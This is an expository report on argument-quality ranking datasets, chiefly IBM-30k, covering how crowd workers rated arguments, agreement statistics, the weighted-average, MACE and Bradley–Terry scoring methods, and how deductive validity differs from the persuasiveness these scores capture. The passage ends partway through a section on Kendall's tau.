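# Argument-Quality Ranking Datasets and Whether Language Models Can Tell Valid Arguments from Invalid Ones

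## What valid, strong and convincing arguments are

An argument-quality dataset is a collection of short arguments with scores from human raters. Researchers in computational argumentation, the branch of language technology that deals with finding, writing and assessing arguments, use these datasets to train and test language models. These models are programs that learn from large amounts of text and can then produce or judge text. The researchers hope for search engines that put the best arguments on a question first, and for software that helps students write. *Towards a Perspectivist Turn in Argument Quality Assessment* (2025) surveys 103 such datasets. A well-known example is IBM-ArgQ-Rank-30kArgs (IBM-30k), a set of 30,497 arguments with crowd ratings that IBM Research published in 2019.

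Logicians call an argument valid if its conclusion follows from its reasons. A high rating does not show that an argument is valid, because people often admire invalid ones. Researchers test models on validity with separate materials: syllogisms (two-premise arguments built on words such as "all" and "no"), collections of fallacies, and proofs that contain a mistake. A language model may rank arguments as people do but fail to recognise valid ones, or the reverse.

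### Validity, soundness and fallacies

*MAFALDA*, a benchmark for fallacy detection (Helwe, Calamai and colleagues, 2023), defines an argument as an assertion, called the conclusion, together with one or more other assertions, called the premises, that the arguer offers to establish it. For example, "All humans are mortal; Socrates is human; therefore Socrates is mortal" has two premises and a conclusion.

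An argument is valid if its conclusion must be true whenever its premises are. It is sound if it is valid and its premises are true. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Validity and Soundness* gives an example that is valid but unsound: all toasters are made of gold, everything made of gold is a time-travel device, so all toasters are time-travel devices. It also gives an invalid argument whose premises and conclusion were all true during John Paul II's papacy: every pope lives at the Vatican, John Paul II lives there, so he must be a pope. This is invalid because a Vatican gardener could also live there. On the dominant view among logicians, validity depends only on form, meaning what remains once letters replace the subject matter. The pope argument has the same form as "All basketballs are round; the Earth is round; therefore the Earth is a basketball". People spot the flaw more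 readily in the basketball version because its conclusion is absurd. This is an instance of belief bias, the tendency to judge validity by whether the conclusion is believable.

Most arguments outside mathematics do not aim to guarantee their conclusions. If the number 12 bus has come late every morning for a month, it will probably come late tomorrow. That is a good argument, but it is invalid because the bus could still come on time. Logicians call such an argument inductively strong, meaning that its premises make the conclusion probable. Inductive strength comes in degrees, and new information can weaken the support. Some informal logicians, who study everyday argument, also call good inductive inferences "valid", as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Informal Logic* explains, but this report uses the word only in its strict deductive sense.

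The word "fallacy" is used less consistently. Helwe and colleagues define a fallacy as an argument whose premises do not entail its conclusion, which would make the argument about the bus a fallacy. Their definition also doesn't fit all of their own examples. One of their examples of circular reasoning is "We know God exists because he made everything". Its premise does entail its conclusion, since nothing can make anything without existing, but nobody who doubts the conclusion would grant the premise. An older and broader definition, that a fallacy is some sort of error in reasoning, covers both this case and plain invalidity. Testing whether a model can detect fallacies is therefore not quite the same as testing whether it can recognise validity.

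### Cogency, effectiveness and reasonableness

Informal logicians judge everyday arguments by cogency, a less strict standard than soundness. An argument is cogent if its premises are acceptable, relevant to the conclusion and sufficient to draw it. Cogency doesn't require the premises to be true, since truth is often unclear in a public dispute, or to guarantee the conclusion deductively.

Cogency, or logical quality, is one of three main dimensions of argument quality in the taxonomy of Wachsmuth, Naderi and colleagues (2017), presented in *Computational Argumentation Quality Assessment in Natural Language*. They based the taxonomy on a survey of argumentation theory going back to Aristotle. The second dimension, rhetorical quality or effectiveness, is how far a text persuades its target audience of the author's stance. The third, dialectical quality or reasonableness, is how far a text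 helps settle the disagreement in a way the audience can accept. The taxonomy also includes eleven sub-dimensions and a score for overall quality, which brings the total to fifteen dimensions. *Towards a Perspectivist Turn in Argument Quality Assessment* describes it as the scheme researchers most commonly adopt.

| Main dimension | Sub-dimension | Meaning of a high score |
|---|---|---|
| Cogency | Local acceptability | The premises are rationally worthy of belief |
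| Cogency | Local relevance | The premises bear on whether to accept the conclusion |
| Cogency | Local sufficiency | Together the premises make it rational to draw the conclusion |
| Effectiveness | Credibility | The author comes across as worthy of trust |
| Effectiveness | Emotional appeal | The emotions it stirs make the audience more open to the argument |
| Effectiveness | Clarity | The language is correct, unambiguous and to the point |
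| Effectiveness | Appropriateness | The style suits the issue and supports credibility and emotion |
| Effectiveness | Arrangement | Issue, arguments and conclusion come in the right order |
| Reasonableness | Global acceptability | The audience accepts both the use of these arguments and their wording |
| Reasonableness | Global relevance | The text helps people to reach a conclusion on the issue |
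| Reasonableness | Global sufficiency | The text rebuts the objections one could anticipate |

None of the fifteen dimensions measures deductive validity. Local sufficiency comes closest, but premises can be locally sufficient without guaranteeing the conclusion. A model could therefore match expert scores on all fifteen dimensions without ever being tested on validity.

Wachsmuth and colleagues also left out "strength", because theorists use it in incompatible ways. Some call an argument strong if it persuades its audience, others if it ought to. In one dataset of 1,000 student essays, for example, the "argument strength" scores represent how many readers each essay would persuade. In what follows, strength means how well an argument supports its conclusion (or, for a critique, how much it damages its target), and convincingness means how far an argument persuades an audience, whether or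 not it should. Some philosophers reserve "convincing" for arguments that would persuade every reasonable being. No dataset can collect labels from that audience, and Wachsmuth and colleagues observe that crowd labels for convincingness in practice reflect effectiveness.

Audiences can judge the same argument differently. When *Rhetoric, Logic, and Dialectic* (Lauscher, Ng and colleagues, 2020) tested the three main dimensions on a five-point scale, three trained linguists gave an apparently ironic defence of state censorship 1, 5 and 2 for effectiveness. *Argument Quality Assessment in the Age of Instruction-Following Large Language Models* (Wachsmuth, Lapesa and colleagues, 2024), a later survey of 83 papers, still named the variety of quality notions and the subjectivity of the judgements as the field's main obstacles.

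### Four arguments about plastic bottles

Suppose a town council is debating whether to ban plastic water bottles, a topic also found in the arguments Wachsmuth and colleagues had experts score. One resident says, "The council should ban any product that does lasting damage and that we can easily do without. Plastic water bottles do lasting damage, and we can easily do without them. So the council should ban them." This argument is valid, and people who worry about litter would find it convincing. It is sound only if its premises are also true, and a household whose tap water ran brown after the last flood would reject the second one.

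A second resident says, "The council should ban everything made from oil. Plastic water bottles are made from oil. So the council should ban them." This argument is also valid, but it will convince almost nobody, because its first premise would mean banning ambulance tyres too.

Suppose a speaker tells a town council about a turtle that washed ashore last month with a bottle cap in its throat. She adds that the next town banned plastic bottles and its beach has been clean ever since, so the council should ban them too. Her argument may well persuade the council, but it is invalid because its premises could all be true and the ban could still be a mistake. The next town might also have hired beach cleaners that year, or a deposit scheme might do more good at less cost. An argument can also be both invalid and unconvincing, such as "The mayor drinks bottled water and nobody likes the mayor,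 so the council should ban plastic bottles."

Each of these arguments is valid if there is no possible situation in which its premises are true and its conclusion is false. Calling one convincing is a prediction about how a particular audience will respond. Raters scoring quality would probably rank the turtle argument above the oil argument, while a logician judging validity would do the reverse. The turtle argument may also be more cogent, because the oil argument has an unacceptable premise, which weakens its cogency but doesn't affect its validity.

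### Unstated premises

The turtle argument is more like most public arguments than the two valid ones are. Feng and Hunter (2026), in *Making Implicit Premises Explicit in Logical Understanding of Enthymemes*, write that real-world arguments are normally enthymemes, which leave a premise or the conclusion unstated. In their example, the only stated premise is that the weather report predicts rain (r), and the conclusion is that you should take an umbrella (u). The argument is invalid as stated because u does not follow from r alone. Adding the premise "if r, then u" makes it valid, even though the speaker has said nothing more.

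Such gaps are hard to count. Pastor and Oostdijk (2026), in *A Resource for Enthymeme Detection in Controversial Political Discourse*, call enthymemes pervasive, yet their annotators marked only about a third of 1,482 tweets on Covid-19 and immigration as containing one. To be marked, a tweet had to leave out a piece that expressed a stance on one of the two topics, and at least two parts of its argument had to be explicit. Tweets with a neutral gap were therefore grouped with tweets that contained no argument. The share of arguments with something missing is surely higher than a third.

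Stating an argument's missing premise often shows critics which claim to dispute. In 2001 the American vice-president Dick Cheney argued that people who enter the country illegally are not lawful combatants and so do not deserve treatment as prisoners of war. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds the missing premise that only lawful combatants deserve such treatment. The argument is then valid, and critics can dispute the added premise. But adding premises does not always make an argument valid. In *Implicit Knowledge in Argumentative Texts*, Becker, Korfhage and Frank (2019) asked trained annotators to add the fewest simple sentences that would connect a claim to its reason. For "capital punishment is not a solution, as the courts may make mistakes", they added that courts decide on capital punishment and that mistakes do not lead to solutions. These additions make the connection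 clear, but the argument is still invalid on a strict reading, since a process that may go wrong may also go right.

Any argument, even the heckler's, can be made valid by adding the premise "if the stated premises are true, then so is the conclusion". In *The Problem of Missing Premises*, the philosopher Trudy Govier uses this point against deductivism, the view that all good arguments are deductively valid and that a critic should fill in missing premises until an argument is valid. Deductivism is attractive because it brings hidden assumptions into the open, but if the critic may always repair the inference, no argument is ever invalid and there are no fallacies left to find. The critic also learns nothing new from the added conditional, since assessing it means assessing the original step from premises to conclusion. A more general premise would be informative (for the turtle argument,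 "a council should copy any ban that a neighbour has tried with success"), but it may attribute to the speaker a sweeping claim she never made and would not defend.

Pastor and Oostdijk answer the objection by requiring any conditional that annotators add to match a recognised pattern of everyday reasoning, such as relying on someone in a position to know. This rules out arbitrary additions but still leaves room for interpretation. Whether a one-sentence debate argument is valid therefore depends on which unstated premises a reader attributes to it. Tests of validity mostly use artificial arguments, such as syllogisms, because these can state all their premises. Because everyday arguments often leave premises unstated, a low validity rate among them would be a poor measure of their worth.

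### Statistics and two terms from machine learning

Studies of ranking mostly report correlations. The Pearson correlation, r, measures how closely two sets of scores follow a straight line. It ranges from −1 to 1, and 0 means there is no linear relation. To calculate it, one subtracts the human average from each human score and the model's average from each model score, multiplies the two differences for each argument, and adds up the products. This total is then divided by the square root of the product of the two sums of squared differences. If people score four arguments 1, 2, 3 and 4 and a model scores them 1, 2, 3 and 10, the products add up to 14, the sums of squares are 5 and 50, and r is 14/√250, or about 0.89. If the model instead scored them 4, 5, 6 and 7, r would be 1, even though each score is three points too high.

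Spearman correlation, written ρ, applies the same calculation to ranks instead of scores. The model that gave scores of 1, 2, 3 and 10 ranked the arguments in the same order as the people did, so its ρ is 1. If a model swaps the middle two, its ranks are 1, 3, 2 and 4, and its ρ is 0.8.

Wachsmuth and colleagues calculated Pearson correlations between experts' scores for different dimensions of argument quality across 304 arguments. Cogency and effectiveness correlated at 0.81, and each correlated with overall quality at above 0.8. This could be because sound logic persuades these readers, or because their general impression of a text affects every score they give it. Emotional appeal correlated with effectiveness at only 0.31, but 235 of the texts had the same middling score for emotional appeal, and scores that vary so little are unlikely to correlate strongly with anything.

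Cohen's kappa, κ, measures how often two judges choose the same label, corrected for the agreement expected by chance. Suppose each of two judges calls eight of ten arguments valid and two invalid, and they agree on eight of the ten. Observed agreement is 0.8. Random labelling in those proportions would produce agreement on 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68 of the cases. Kappa is the judges' agreement above chance divided by the maximum possible agreement above chance: (0.8 − 0.68)/(1 − 0.68), or about 0.38. The correction matters in real data. Over most of Pastor and Oostdijk's tweets, pairs of annotators gave the same label 73.4% of the time, while Krippendorff's alpha, a measure related to kappa that can handle more than two raters, was 0.453.

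The usual score for finding fallacies or mistakes is F1, which combines precision (the share of flagged cases that are real) with recall (the share of real cases that the model flags). Suppose 5 of 20 arguments contain a fallacy, and a model flags 8 arguments, 4 of them correctly. Its precision is 4/8 = 0.5 and its recall is 4/5 = 0.8. F1 is their harmonic mean, 2 × 0.5 × 0.8/(0.5 + 0.8), or about 0.62. The model classifies 15 of the 20 arguments correctly. A model that flagged nothing would also classify 15 correctly, but its recall and F1 would be 0.

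Fine-tuning means training an existing model further on examples of one task, such as arguments that people have scored. Chain of thought is reasoning that a model writes out before it answers. *Argument Quality Assessment with Large Language Models* (Ocampo, Nyiranziza and Ceolin, 2026) uses the term more loosely. In its "chain-of-thought" condition, the instructions list the sub-dimensions to consider, but the model may output only its verdict.

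## How crowds rated the arguments in IBM-30k

The scores in IBM-30k come from paid online workers, who read short arguments one at a time and said whether each was good enough to use in a speech. Earlier researchers had asked workers to compare arguments in pairs. Rating single arguments costs much less when there are thousands of them, but workers who rate this way agree only slightly more often than they would by chance, and researchers disagree about how useful an average of their answers is.

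### Comparing arguments in pairs

Habernal and Gurevych (2016), in *Which argument is more convincing?*, thought that a convincingness score for a single argument would depend too heavily on the rater's beliefs and background, but that people could still say which of two arguments was better. They took comments of 10 to 110 words from two debate websites and kept 16 debates, including one on whether to ban plastic water bottles. Both arguments in a pair came from the same side of the same debate, so workers could not simply vote for the side they favoured.

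Five workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs, judged each of 16,927 pairs of arguments. They chose the more convincing argument or called the two equal, and briefly explained why. The instructions told them to be objective and not to judge whether the claims were true. In one pair, both arguments were for compulsory physical education. The first was that a lack of exercise had caused 112,000 deaths in 2011, and the second was a taunt about rich children who understand nothing else. Four workers preferred the first argument: one liked its statistics, two liked its focus on health, and one found the second argument harsh. The fifth called them equal, saying neither cited evidence. No worker commented on whether the deaths, even if the figure were right, would show that physical education should be compulsory.

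In a sample of 200 explanations, Habernal and Gurevych found that some workers did praise answers for being logical. Workers also praised examples, outside sources, moral conviction and a more intellectual tone. In *What makes a convincing argument?*, they then labeled 26,000 explanations, covering 9,111 pairs, by the strengths and flaws that workers had named.

The comparisons were fairly consistent. They form a contradictory loop when workers prefer argument A to B, B to C, and C to A. Excluding ties, each topic (one side of a debate) had about 400 usable pairs on average, and Habernal and Gurevych had to drop only about 35 of them to remove every loop. They also used the comparisons to rank 1,052 arguments by convincingness.

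This method becomes expensive as a collection grows, because the number of pairs rises from 435 for 30 arguments to 79,800 for 400. Habernal and Gurevych needed about 3,900 workers and $5,520 to compare roughly a thousand arguments.

### Rating arguments one at a time

IBM was developing Speech by Crowd, a service that collects arguments from large audiences and builds a narrative from them, and needed a way to pick out the best ones. In *Automatic Argument Quality Assessment*, Toledo, Gretz and colleagues (2019) collected 6,257 arguments of 8 to 36 words from members of debating clubs and from people who attended trials of the service. For each argument, 15 to 17 workers answered yes or no when asked whether, disregarding their own opinion, they would recommend that "a friend preparing a speech" for or against the topic use the argument "as is". The score was the share who said yes.

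Other workers compared 14,000 pairs of these arguments and chose the one in each pair that they thought most people would prefer. Toledo and colleagues used these choices to check the two methods against each other. In 75% of pairs, the argument with the higher individual score also won the comparison, and this rose to 84.3% when the scores differed by more than 0.5. These figures probably overstate the agreement a little, because the researchers selected only pairs whose scores differed by at least 0.2, and closer pairs would presumably match less often.

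IBM's arguments were also cleaner than the website comments. About 38% of the comments contained broken text, such as stray links or unrecognisable words, compared with 5% of IBM's arguments. Another weakness of the comments was that the longer argument won 76% of the time among the pairs Habernal and Gurevych kept after filtering. This fits the workers' explanations, which mostly favoured the argument with more information. In IBM's pairs, the longer argument won only 55% of the time, partly because Toledo and colleagues had paired arguments of similar length.

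### How IBM built IBM-30k

*A Large-scale Dataset for Argument Quality Ranking* (Gretz, Friedman and colleagues, 2019) used the same question for a set about five times as large. The set covers 71 controversial topics, each phrased as a proposal, such as "We should abolish capital punishment". Workers on Figure Eight, another marketplace for online jobs, saw one topic at a time and wrote one argument for the proposal and one against it, in their own words. Each argument had to be between 35 and 210 characters long, and nobody could write more than six on a topic. In total, 280 people wrote 30,497 arguments. Annotators who worked closely with IBM's team wrote 8.6% of them, and crowd workers wrote the rest.

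IBM told writers in advance what standard the raters would apply, which was that a good argument is one that somebody preparing a speech would probably use unchanged. It also paid writers extra if their arguments later received high ratings. This may help explain why the raters said yes more often than no.

Ten workers said whether they would recommend that a friend use each argument as is in a speech supporting or contesting the topic, regardless of their personal opinion. Gretz and colleagues chose a yes-or-no question because people use longer scales differently, so one rater's 6 out of 10 might be another's 8. They combined the ten answers into a score from 0 to 1, giving more weight to workers who tended to agree with others. A score of 1 means that everyone whose vote counted said yes.

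The workers also marked each argument's stance, for or against the topic. For one argument in five, the task included a hidden test question about stance, to check that workers were reading carefully. IBM ignored all answers from anyone who failed more than 20% of these tests, usually 5% to 10% of the workers on a task. It had also restricted the job to 600 people whose answers tended to match those of other workers in earlier IBM tasks.

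Even these workers often disagreed about quality. Their average kappa was 0.83 for stance but only 0.12 for quality. If two workers each recommend 70% of the arguments, they would agree 58% of the time by chance (0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3), and a kappa of 0.12 would mean they agree about 63% of the time. If half the arguments are on each side of their topics, a kappa of 0.83 for stance means workers agree on more than 91% of them.

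| | Habernal and Gurevych | Toledo and colleagues | IBM-30k |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source of the arguments | Two debate websites | Debating clubs and trial audiences | Paid online writers and some IBM annotators |
| Number of arguments | 1,052 | 6,257 | 30,497 |
| Subjects of debate | 16 | 11 | 71 |
| Permitted length | 10–110 words | 8–36 words | 35–210 characters |
| What raters decided | Which of two arguments is more convincing | Whether an argument suits a speech; which of two most people would prefer | Whether an argument suits a speech |
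| Raters per item | 5 | 15–17 | 10 |

### High-rated and low-rated arguments

Gretz and colleagues give four examples:

| Argument | Topic | Score |
|---|---|---|
| "the interest rates are too high and trap people in debt" | Payday loans should be banned | 1 |
| "racial profiling unfairly targets minorities and the poor" | We should end racial profiling | 1 |
| "i think the same as you, they should ban" | Payday loans should be banned | 0.09 |
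| "we should subsidize student loans for reach excelent education" | We should subsidize student loans | 0.05 |

The low-rated argument about payday loans has no reason, and the one about student loans has a weak reason in broken English. Both high-rated arguments have a clear, brief reason, but neither is valid as written. To conclude from high interest rates that the loans should be banned, a reader must add a premise like "the government should ban any loan that traps people in debt".

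Hugging Face, a website for sharing AI models and data, displays about a hundred more arguments on the dataset's page, *argument quality ranking 30k*. One with a score of 1 defends the death penalty. Its writer says that punishment should be proportional to the crime, and that capital punishment is therefore "the only legitimate response" to first-degree murder. This is invalid, since life imprisonment might also be proportional. An argument for legalising polygamy, "a lifestyle that does not hurt others should be legal", scored only 0.46. It becomes valid if one adds that polygamy is such a lifestyle, though many people would dispute that premise. The first example shows that workers could unanimously recommend an invalid argument, but two hand-picked examples can't show how often invalid arguments received high ratings.

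Arguments with similar reasoning can also receive different scores. An argument that a mandatory retirement age "helps employers regularly refresh the workforce with fresh talent" scored 0.52. Another, that compulsory retirement opens up jobs at predictable times so that younger workers can enter as older ones leave, scored 0.91. The second explains better how the policy works, which may be why crowd workers preferred it, but with only ten votes for each argument, some of the gap could be chance. Arguments with spelling mistakes did not always lose votes. One against banning surrogacy scored 1 despite containing "disasterous" and "happenn".

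### What three experts found in the arguments

To find out which qualities the crowd had rewarded, Gretz and colleagues used Wachsmuth and colleagues' taxonomy of fifteen dimensions of argument quality. They divided the dataset into five equal groups by score and drew 100 arguments evenly from them. Three experts, who did not know which group an argument came from, rated each one from 1 to 3 on ten of the dimensions. The researchers left out appropriateness, arrangement, credibility, emotional appeal and reasonableness, which they did not expect to reveal much about these texts.

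Arguments from the top fifth averaged 0.72 points higher on global relevance than arguments from the bottom fifth. This was the largest gap, followed by 0.64 for effectiveness. Gretz and colleagues conclude that high-rated arguments differ from low-rated ones mainly in how closely they relate to the topic and how effectively the writer presents them. Closeness to the topic is a loose reading of global relevance, which the taxonomy defines as how far a text helps people reach a conclusion on the issue. The comment "i think the same as you, they should ban" is on topic but doesn't help anyone reach a conclusion.

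The remaining ten dimensions included cogency and its three parts. Gretz and colleagues give no separate figures for these, reporting only that on every dimension the top group averaged higher than the middle groups, which averaged higher than the bottom group. The experts therefore found high-rated arguments more cogent, but the gap was no larger than the 0.64 for effectiveness.

That gap is weak evidence that the crowd noticed good logic. As in the study by Wachsmuth and colleagues, the experts' general impression of a text may have affected every score they gave it. Each group also had only twenty arguments, so the dimensions might rank differently in another sample. Even a large and reliable gap in cogency would not show that the high-rated arguments were valid.

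An IBM-30k score therefore measures how willing a panel of about ten selected workers was to recommend a short text for a speech. Nobody asked the workers whether the reasons were true or whether the conclusion followed from them. Some workers probably answered no because they noticed a gap in the reasoning, but the score does not separate those answers from objections to grammar or dullness. The question also favours lines that work when spoken aloud. Toledo and colleagues chose it partly because they expected it to favour efficient phrasing and lower the scores of texts with typing errors.

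### Does the low agreement matter?

A kappa of 0.12 could be taken as a sign that the data is poor. Two workers agree only slightly more often than chance, so an argument's score may depend mostly on which ten people rated it. A model trained on such scores would learn a good deal of noise, and failing to reproduce them would not count against it.

IBM's researchers reply that they expect low agreement because judging quality is subjective. Toledo and colleagues, whose workers agreed on quality with a kappa of 0.10, give three reasons to think the scores are still meaningful. The workers agreed well on stance (0.69), which suggests that they had read the arguments. The individual scores mostly matched the results of the pairwise comparisons. Finally, a model could learn to predict the scores to some extent, which would be impossible if they were random.

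The agreement on stance is the weakest of these reasons. Both IBM teams removed workers who failed test questions about stance, so those who remained were bound to agree on it fairly well. Stance is also much easier to judge than quality, and a worker who had read every word could still answer the quality question carelessly. The model's success shows that the scores contain a pattern, but the pattern might lie in spelling and phrasing rather than in the reasoning.

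The match with the pairwise comparisons is better evidence, because workers reached similar verdicts using a different method. The comparisons were also more reliable, with a kappa of 0.42. When new workers judged 500 of the pairs a few months later, each argument's share of the votes correlated with its original share at 0.81. However, the researchers had chosen pairs likely to have a clear winner, so pairwise comparison may not always work this well.

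Toledo and colleagues also split the workers who had rated each argument into two groups of at least seven and found a correlation of 0.53 between the groups' average scores. Gretz and colleagues did the same for IBM-30k with groups of five and got 0.42. Purely random answers would produce a correlation close to zero, so the scores contain some information. But the objection holds for individual arguments, because two panels of five would often disagree about which of two arguments was better. Small differences in score therefore deserve little trust.

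Subjectivity is only one possible explanation for the disagreement. Workers may have had different tastes, but some may have been careless. They may also have understood the question differently, with one considering whether the friend would sound fluent and another whether the audience would change its mind. Any of these would lower kappa, so a low kappa doesn't identify the cause.

*Towards a Perspectivist Turn in Argument Quality Assessment* argues that researchers should stop treating such disagreement as a fault to average away. A perspectivist dataset keeps every rater's answer, so that a model can learn how different people judge an argument instead of one supposedly correct score. This would preserve minority views, which a majority vote can erase, and help speakers predict how a particular audience will receive an argument. The survey also criticises excluding raters because they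 disagree with their peers, saying that this treats diversity as error and makes the remaining group too uniform. The same criticism applies to IBM-30k, since IBM chose its 600 workers for their past agreement with others and gave less weight to those who agreed less.

The survey supports its case with three sets of ratings of the same 304 arguments. Raters scored overall quality from 1 to 3, and the survey measured their agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. The experts, who had developed the taxonomy, reached 0.44, students 0.23 and crowd workers 0.14. The survey takes the experts' modest figure as clear evidence of subjectivity, and ignorance of the definitions is an unlikely explanation because the experts wrote them. But the much lower figures for students and crowd workers suggest that training matters too. Some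 of the crowd's disagreement may come from confusion about the task rather than from differences in perspective worth preserving.

The survey also calculated that a model that had perfectly learned one group's average scores for overall quality would be off by an average of 0.43 to 0.69 points when tested on another group's, on a scale that spans two points. Students' averages were nearly useless for predicting experts' averages, while crowd workers' averages followed the same general trend as experts'. A model's test score therefore depends heavily on whose ratings researchers use.

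According to the survey, some disagreement is error, and there is still no solution to the problem of telling error from genuine difference. Individual votes would help, because if the same workers repeatedly sided together, for example by favouring statistics over personal stories, that would suggest a shared standard rather than carelessness. Only 24 of the 103 datasets in the survey include individual votes, and IBM-30k is not one of them. Its files on Hugging Face contain only combined scores, so outside researchers cannot check how much of the disagreement behind the 0.12 came from differences in taste.

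Later researchers have tried to improve on IBM-30k by changing who supplies and rates the arguments. In 2023, Joshi, Pitre and Haribhakta published ArgAnalysis35K, a slightly larger set of about 35,000 items that draws on competitive debating and pairs each argument with an analysis explaining it. According to the survey *Towards a Perspectivist Turn in Argument Quality Assessment*, its raters came from a deliberate mix of debating circuits, and only four other datasets surveyed selected raters for a balance of backgrounds or political views. Experienced debaters may pay more attention to gaps in reasoning than IBM's workers did, and the added analysis gives them more reasoning to judge. But the survey classifies both datasets under overall quality, so a high score in ArgAnalysis35K could still reflect good delivery as much as good logic.

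## How arguments are ranked and rankings scored

IBM ranked the arguments in IBM-30k by converting ten yes-or-no votes on each argument into a single score. Researchers who collect comparisons between arguments convert wins and losses into scores instead. Both then measure how closely a model's ranking matches the human one, and the choice of measure can change which model scores best.

### Turning votes into scores

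Toledo and colleagues used the plain share of yes votes. For the weighted score in IBM-30k, Gretz and colleagues defined a worker's reliability as her average kappa with all the other workers who had judged at least 50 of the same arguments. An argument's weighted average is

score = (total reliability of the workers who said yes) ÷ (total reliability of all the workers who voted)

Suppose five workers with reliabilities of 0.20, 0.15, 0.10, 0.10 and 0.05 rate an argument, and the first three say yes while the last two say no. The weighted average is 0.45/0.60, or 0.75. This is higher than the plain share of yes votes, 0.60, because the two most reliable workers said yes. The score comes close to 0 or 1 only when almost everyone agrees. Because IBM's workers said yes more often than no, most scores are in the upper half of the scale, and the number of arguments falls almost steadily as the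 score goes from 1 towards 0.

The alternative is MACE (Multi-Annotator Competence Estimation). *Learning Whom to Trust with MACE* (Hovy, Berg-Kirkpatrick and colleagues, 2013) introduced this program to deal with workers who click carelessly to earn more. Under its model, every item has one true label, and a worker either gives that label or answers out of a habit unrelated to the item, such as always choosing the first option. Her trustworthiness is the probability that she gives the true label. Nobody knows the true labels or the workers' trustworthiness in advance, so the program starts from random guesses. It estimates the labels from the workers' trustworthiness, then the trustworthiness from the labels, and repeats this until the two fit the votes well. IBM's second score for each argument is MACE's probability that the true label is "yes".

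An invented example shows how MACE's score differs from a weighted average. Suppose ten workers each give the true label half the time and otherwise say yes or no at random. Each worker says yes with probability 0.75 if the true label is yes and 0.25 if it is no, so every yes vote triples the odds that the true label is yes, and every no vote divides them by three. With seven yes votes and three no votes, the odds are 3⁴ to 1, or 81 to 1, and MACE's score is 0.99. The weighted average would be 0.70 with all ten workers weighted equally. With six yes votes MACE's score would be 0.90, and with four it would be 0.10. Small majorities produce scores near the ends of the scale, and a chart of MACE scores for IBM-30k is U-shaped.

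MACE suits questions with a correct answer. It assumes that careful workers always give the correct label, but Hovy and colleagues admit that this does not always hold, even for the tasks they tested, such as deciding which of two events came first. The assumption fits argument quality less well. If seven workers in ten would use an argument and three would not because their tastes differ, a score of 0.70 describes the situation better than 0.99.

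The weighted average also has a weakness, since kappa does not always show which workers are reliable. Across Hovy and colleagues' three tasks, workers' average kappa correlated with their accuracy at 0.70, 0.80 and 0.13. The low figure came from a task in which almost everyone correctly chose the same few labels, which makes kappa misleadingly small. For the best version of MACE, the correlation was at least 0.90 on all three tasks. Yes votes outnumber no votes in IBM-30k, so kappa may be misleading for some of its workers too, though nobody can check this without the correct answers.

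### Testing the scores against new votes

Gretz and colleagues tested both scores by asking workers to compare arguments directly. They grouped pairs of arguments from the same side of the same topic into four bands by the difference in score, and drew 150 pairs from each band. Seven workers judged each pair, and the researchers dropped pairs on which fewer than 70% agreed. The table gives the share of the remaining pairs in which workers preferred the higher-scoring argument.

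| Difference in score | Weighted average | MACE |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 0.25 | 0.66 | 0.64 |
| 0.25 to 0.50 | 0.74 | 0.77 |
| 0.50 to 0.75 | 0.90 | 0.81 |
| Above 0.75 | 1.00 | 0.88 |

When the weighted-average scores of two arguments differed by more than 0.75, the workers chose the higher-scored argument every time, but fewer than 1% of pairs differ by that much. With MACE scores, 19.5% do. When scores are close together, the order matches the workers' choice only about two times in three, compared with half the time for guessing, and the researchers had raised that match rate by removing the pairs that divided the workers most.

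MACE and the weighted average order about 20% of pairs differently. Gretz and colleagues had workers judge 850 of these pairs, and among those with a clear winner the workers sided with MACE 55% of the time. Workers also preferred both methods to the plain share of yes votes, siding with MACE in 61% of such disagreements and with the weighted average in 59%. The split-half test, which compares the scores from two groups of five workers, was also inconclusive. The Pearson correlation was 0.42 for both methods, while the Spearman correlation was 0.36 for the weighted average and 0.42 for MACE. IBM released both sets of scores, but Gretz and colleagues lean towards the weighted average because they wanted a gradual scale.

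### Turning comparisons into scores

With pairwise data, the share of comparisons an argument wins can mislead, because one argument may have met weak opponents and another strong ones. The Bradley–Terry model corrects for this. It gives each argument a positive number called its strength, p, and assumes that the probability of workers preferring argument i to argument j is

P(i beats j) = pᵢ / (pᵢ + pⱼ)

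A program then finds the strengths that make the workers' actual choices most probable.

Suppose 15 workers compare each pair among three of the earlier arguments for banning plastic bottles, those about the turtle, the oil and the unpopular mayor. The turtle beats the oil by 10 votes to 5, the oil beats the mayor by 10 to 5, and the turtle beats the mayor by 12 to 3. Strengths of 4, 2 and 1 fit these results exactly, since 4/(4 + 2) = 10/15, 2/(2 + 1) = 10/15 and 4/(4 + 1) = 12/15. Only the ratios matter, so 8, 4 and 2 would fit equally well. If nobody had compared the turtle with the mayor, the other two results would still give 4, 2 and 1, and the model would predict that the turtle beats the mayor 80% of the time.

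This prediction depends on the assumption that a single strength explains all of an argument's results. If the mayor had beaten the turtle, the votes would form a loop and no set of strengths could match them. Loops seem to be rare. Toledo and colleagues found 892 trios of arguments in which workers had compared every pair, and 96.2% had no loop. Even if workers had chosen at random, about 75% of trios would have had no loop.

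Researchers need not compare every pair, because the model can fill in missing results. In *Efficient Pairwise Annotation of Argument Quality*, Gienapp, Stein and colleagues (2020) arranged arguments in groups around a ring and compared each argument only with those in its own group and the two neighbouring groups. They tested this on 20 topics from Habernal and Gurevych's data, with 32 arguments each. With one vote per pair and 14% of all the votes, the scores correlated at 0.92 with those from the full data. With 7% of the votes, the correlation was 0.82. Spreading a fixed number of votes over more pairs worked better than collecting several votes on the same pair. These correlations are somewhat inflated because the full data include the sampled votes, so votes from a new panel of workers would probably produce lower agreement.

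An argument that wins every comparison has no finite best-fitting strength, since a larger number always fits better. Gienapp and colleagues therefore added an imaginary argument that wins once and loses once against every real one. To allow for ties, they added a parameter θ, which is at least 1, and changed the probability that i beats j to pᵢ/(pᵢ + θpⱼ). If two arguments are equally strong and θ is 1.5, each wins 40% of the time and they tie the other 20%. Ocampo and colleagues later used a simpler method on the same dataset, counting each tie as one win for each argument.

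### Comparing a model's ranking with the human one

Pearson correlation compares scores and Spearman correlation compares ranks. A third measure, Kendall's tau (τ), counts pairs. With no ties,

τ = (pairs in the right order − pairs in the wrong order) ÷ all pairs

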